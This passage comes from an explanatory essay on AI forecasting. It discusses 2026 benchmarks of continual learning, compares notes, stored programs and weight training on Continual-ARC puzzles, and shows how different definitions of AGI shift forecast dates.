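If models could learn lasting skills from a small amount of real experience, the second and third cases would become much easier. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted in 2025 that this problem would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Patel and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever expected it to remain a major bottleneck. The AI newsletter Interconnects considered it mostly a matter of giving the model the right context, and guessed that this would feel like rapid adaptation by 2027.

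Public tests from 2026 show real but limited progress. Snorkel AI's benchmark gives systems sequences of related tasks, such as fixing one bug after another in the same codebase or playing poker repeatedly against an opponent with fixed weaknesses. It compares each system with a copy that forgets everything between tasks. All 12 systems gained from experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its earlier work simply left in the prompt, had the highest overall score. GPT-5.4 with a dedicated memory program gained slightly more from experience but scored lower overall. *Continual Learning Bench*, the conference paper on the benchmark, reports that agents often infer too much from what they have just seen. None of these models is among the current leaders.

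Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, compared written notes with changes to a model's weights. Their systems worked through 200 puzzles of 25 types, each type with its own hidden rule for transforming a grid. A system could ask for worked examples or guess, and each example or wrong guess used up part of a fixed budget. The researchers then froze the system and gave it new puzzles of both familiar and unfamiliar types. They measured how much less of the budget it used than the same system without the earlier experience.

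| What the system kept | Saved on familiar types | Saved on unfamiliar types |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash: notes it chose to write | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: one program per type, following expert instructions | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B: an automatic library of programs | 65% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B: weights trained to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash | 57% | 29% |

In the last column, only the 29% is clearly different from zero. Stored programs helped a system repeat what it had done, while training the weights also made it better at new kinds of puzzle. But Qwen, a small model, was copying a stronger one, GLM, which was given expert guidance that Qwen was not. Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, and neither worked. Those failures matter here because a leading model has no stronger model to copy, though they may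 not carry over to much larger models.

Patel is more hopeful about a version of self-distillation. After a week on a project, a model has useful experience in its context. Developers could train a copy without that context to make the same predictions as the original, which would move the lessons into its weights. This would need only a sign that the week had gone well, not an automatic check. He imagines a system like this by the end of 2027, with users giving each week's work a thumbs up or down. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, took a different route by co-founding Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator.

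### How forecasters can agree on the graph and differ on AGI

Suppose two forecasters read METR's graph in the same way and both expect automated skill training at the end of 2027. They even agree on how fast the pipeline will then spread, and assume that each year it covers a fixed share of the work AI can't yet do. One calls it AGI when AI can do more than half of all work. The other uses Patel's 95%, and for simplicity both start from zero:

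| Share of the remaining work covered each year | More than half of all work | 95% of all work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Early 2031 | Mid-2041 |
| 30% | End of 2029 | Mid-2036 |
| 50% | End of 2028 | Spring 2032 |

At the slowest of these rates, the choice of definition shifts the date of AGI by ten years, far more than most measurement errors in time horizons would. The pace might also slow as the pipeline runs out of tasks that are easy to check, which would delay the 95% date most.

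A third forecaster, who requires AI to learn new work as efficiently as a person, can't get a date from this table. In December 2025 Patel guessed that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years (2030 to 2035), and he put AGI a decade or two away. His more recent forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is much earlier. Someone who defines AGI as the ability to replace AI researchers would expect it at about the same time as automated skill training, or soon after. On Nesov's account, superintelligence could come years after AGI under any of these definitions.

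The choice of definition once had financial consequences too, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained terms that depended on AGI arriving. According to Huxiu, the companies have replaced that condition with a fixed period.
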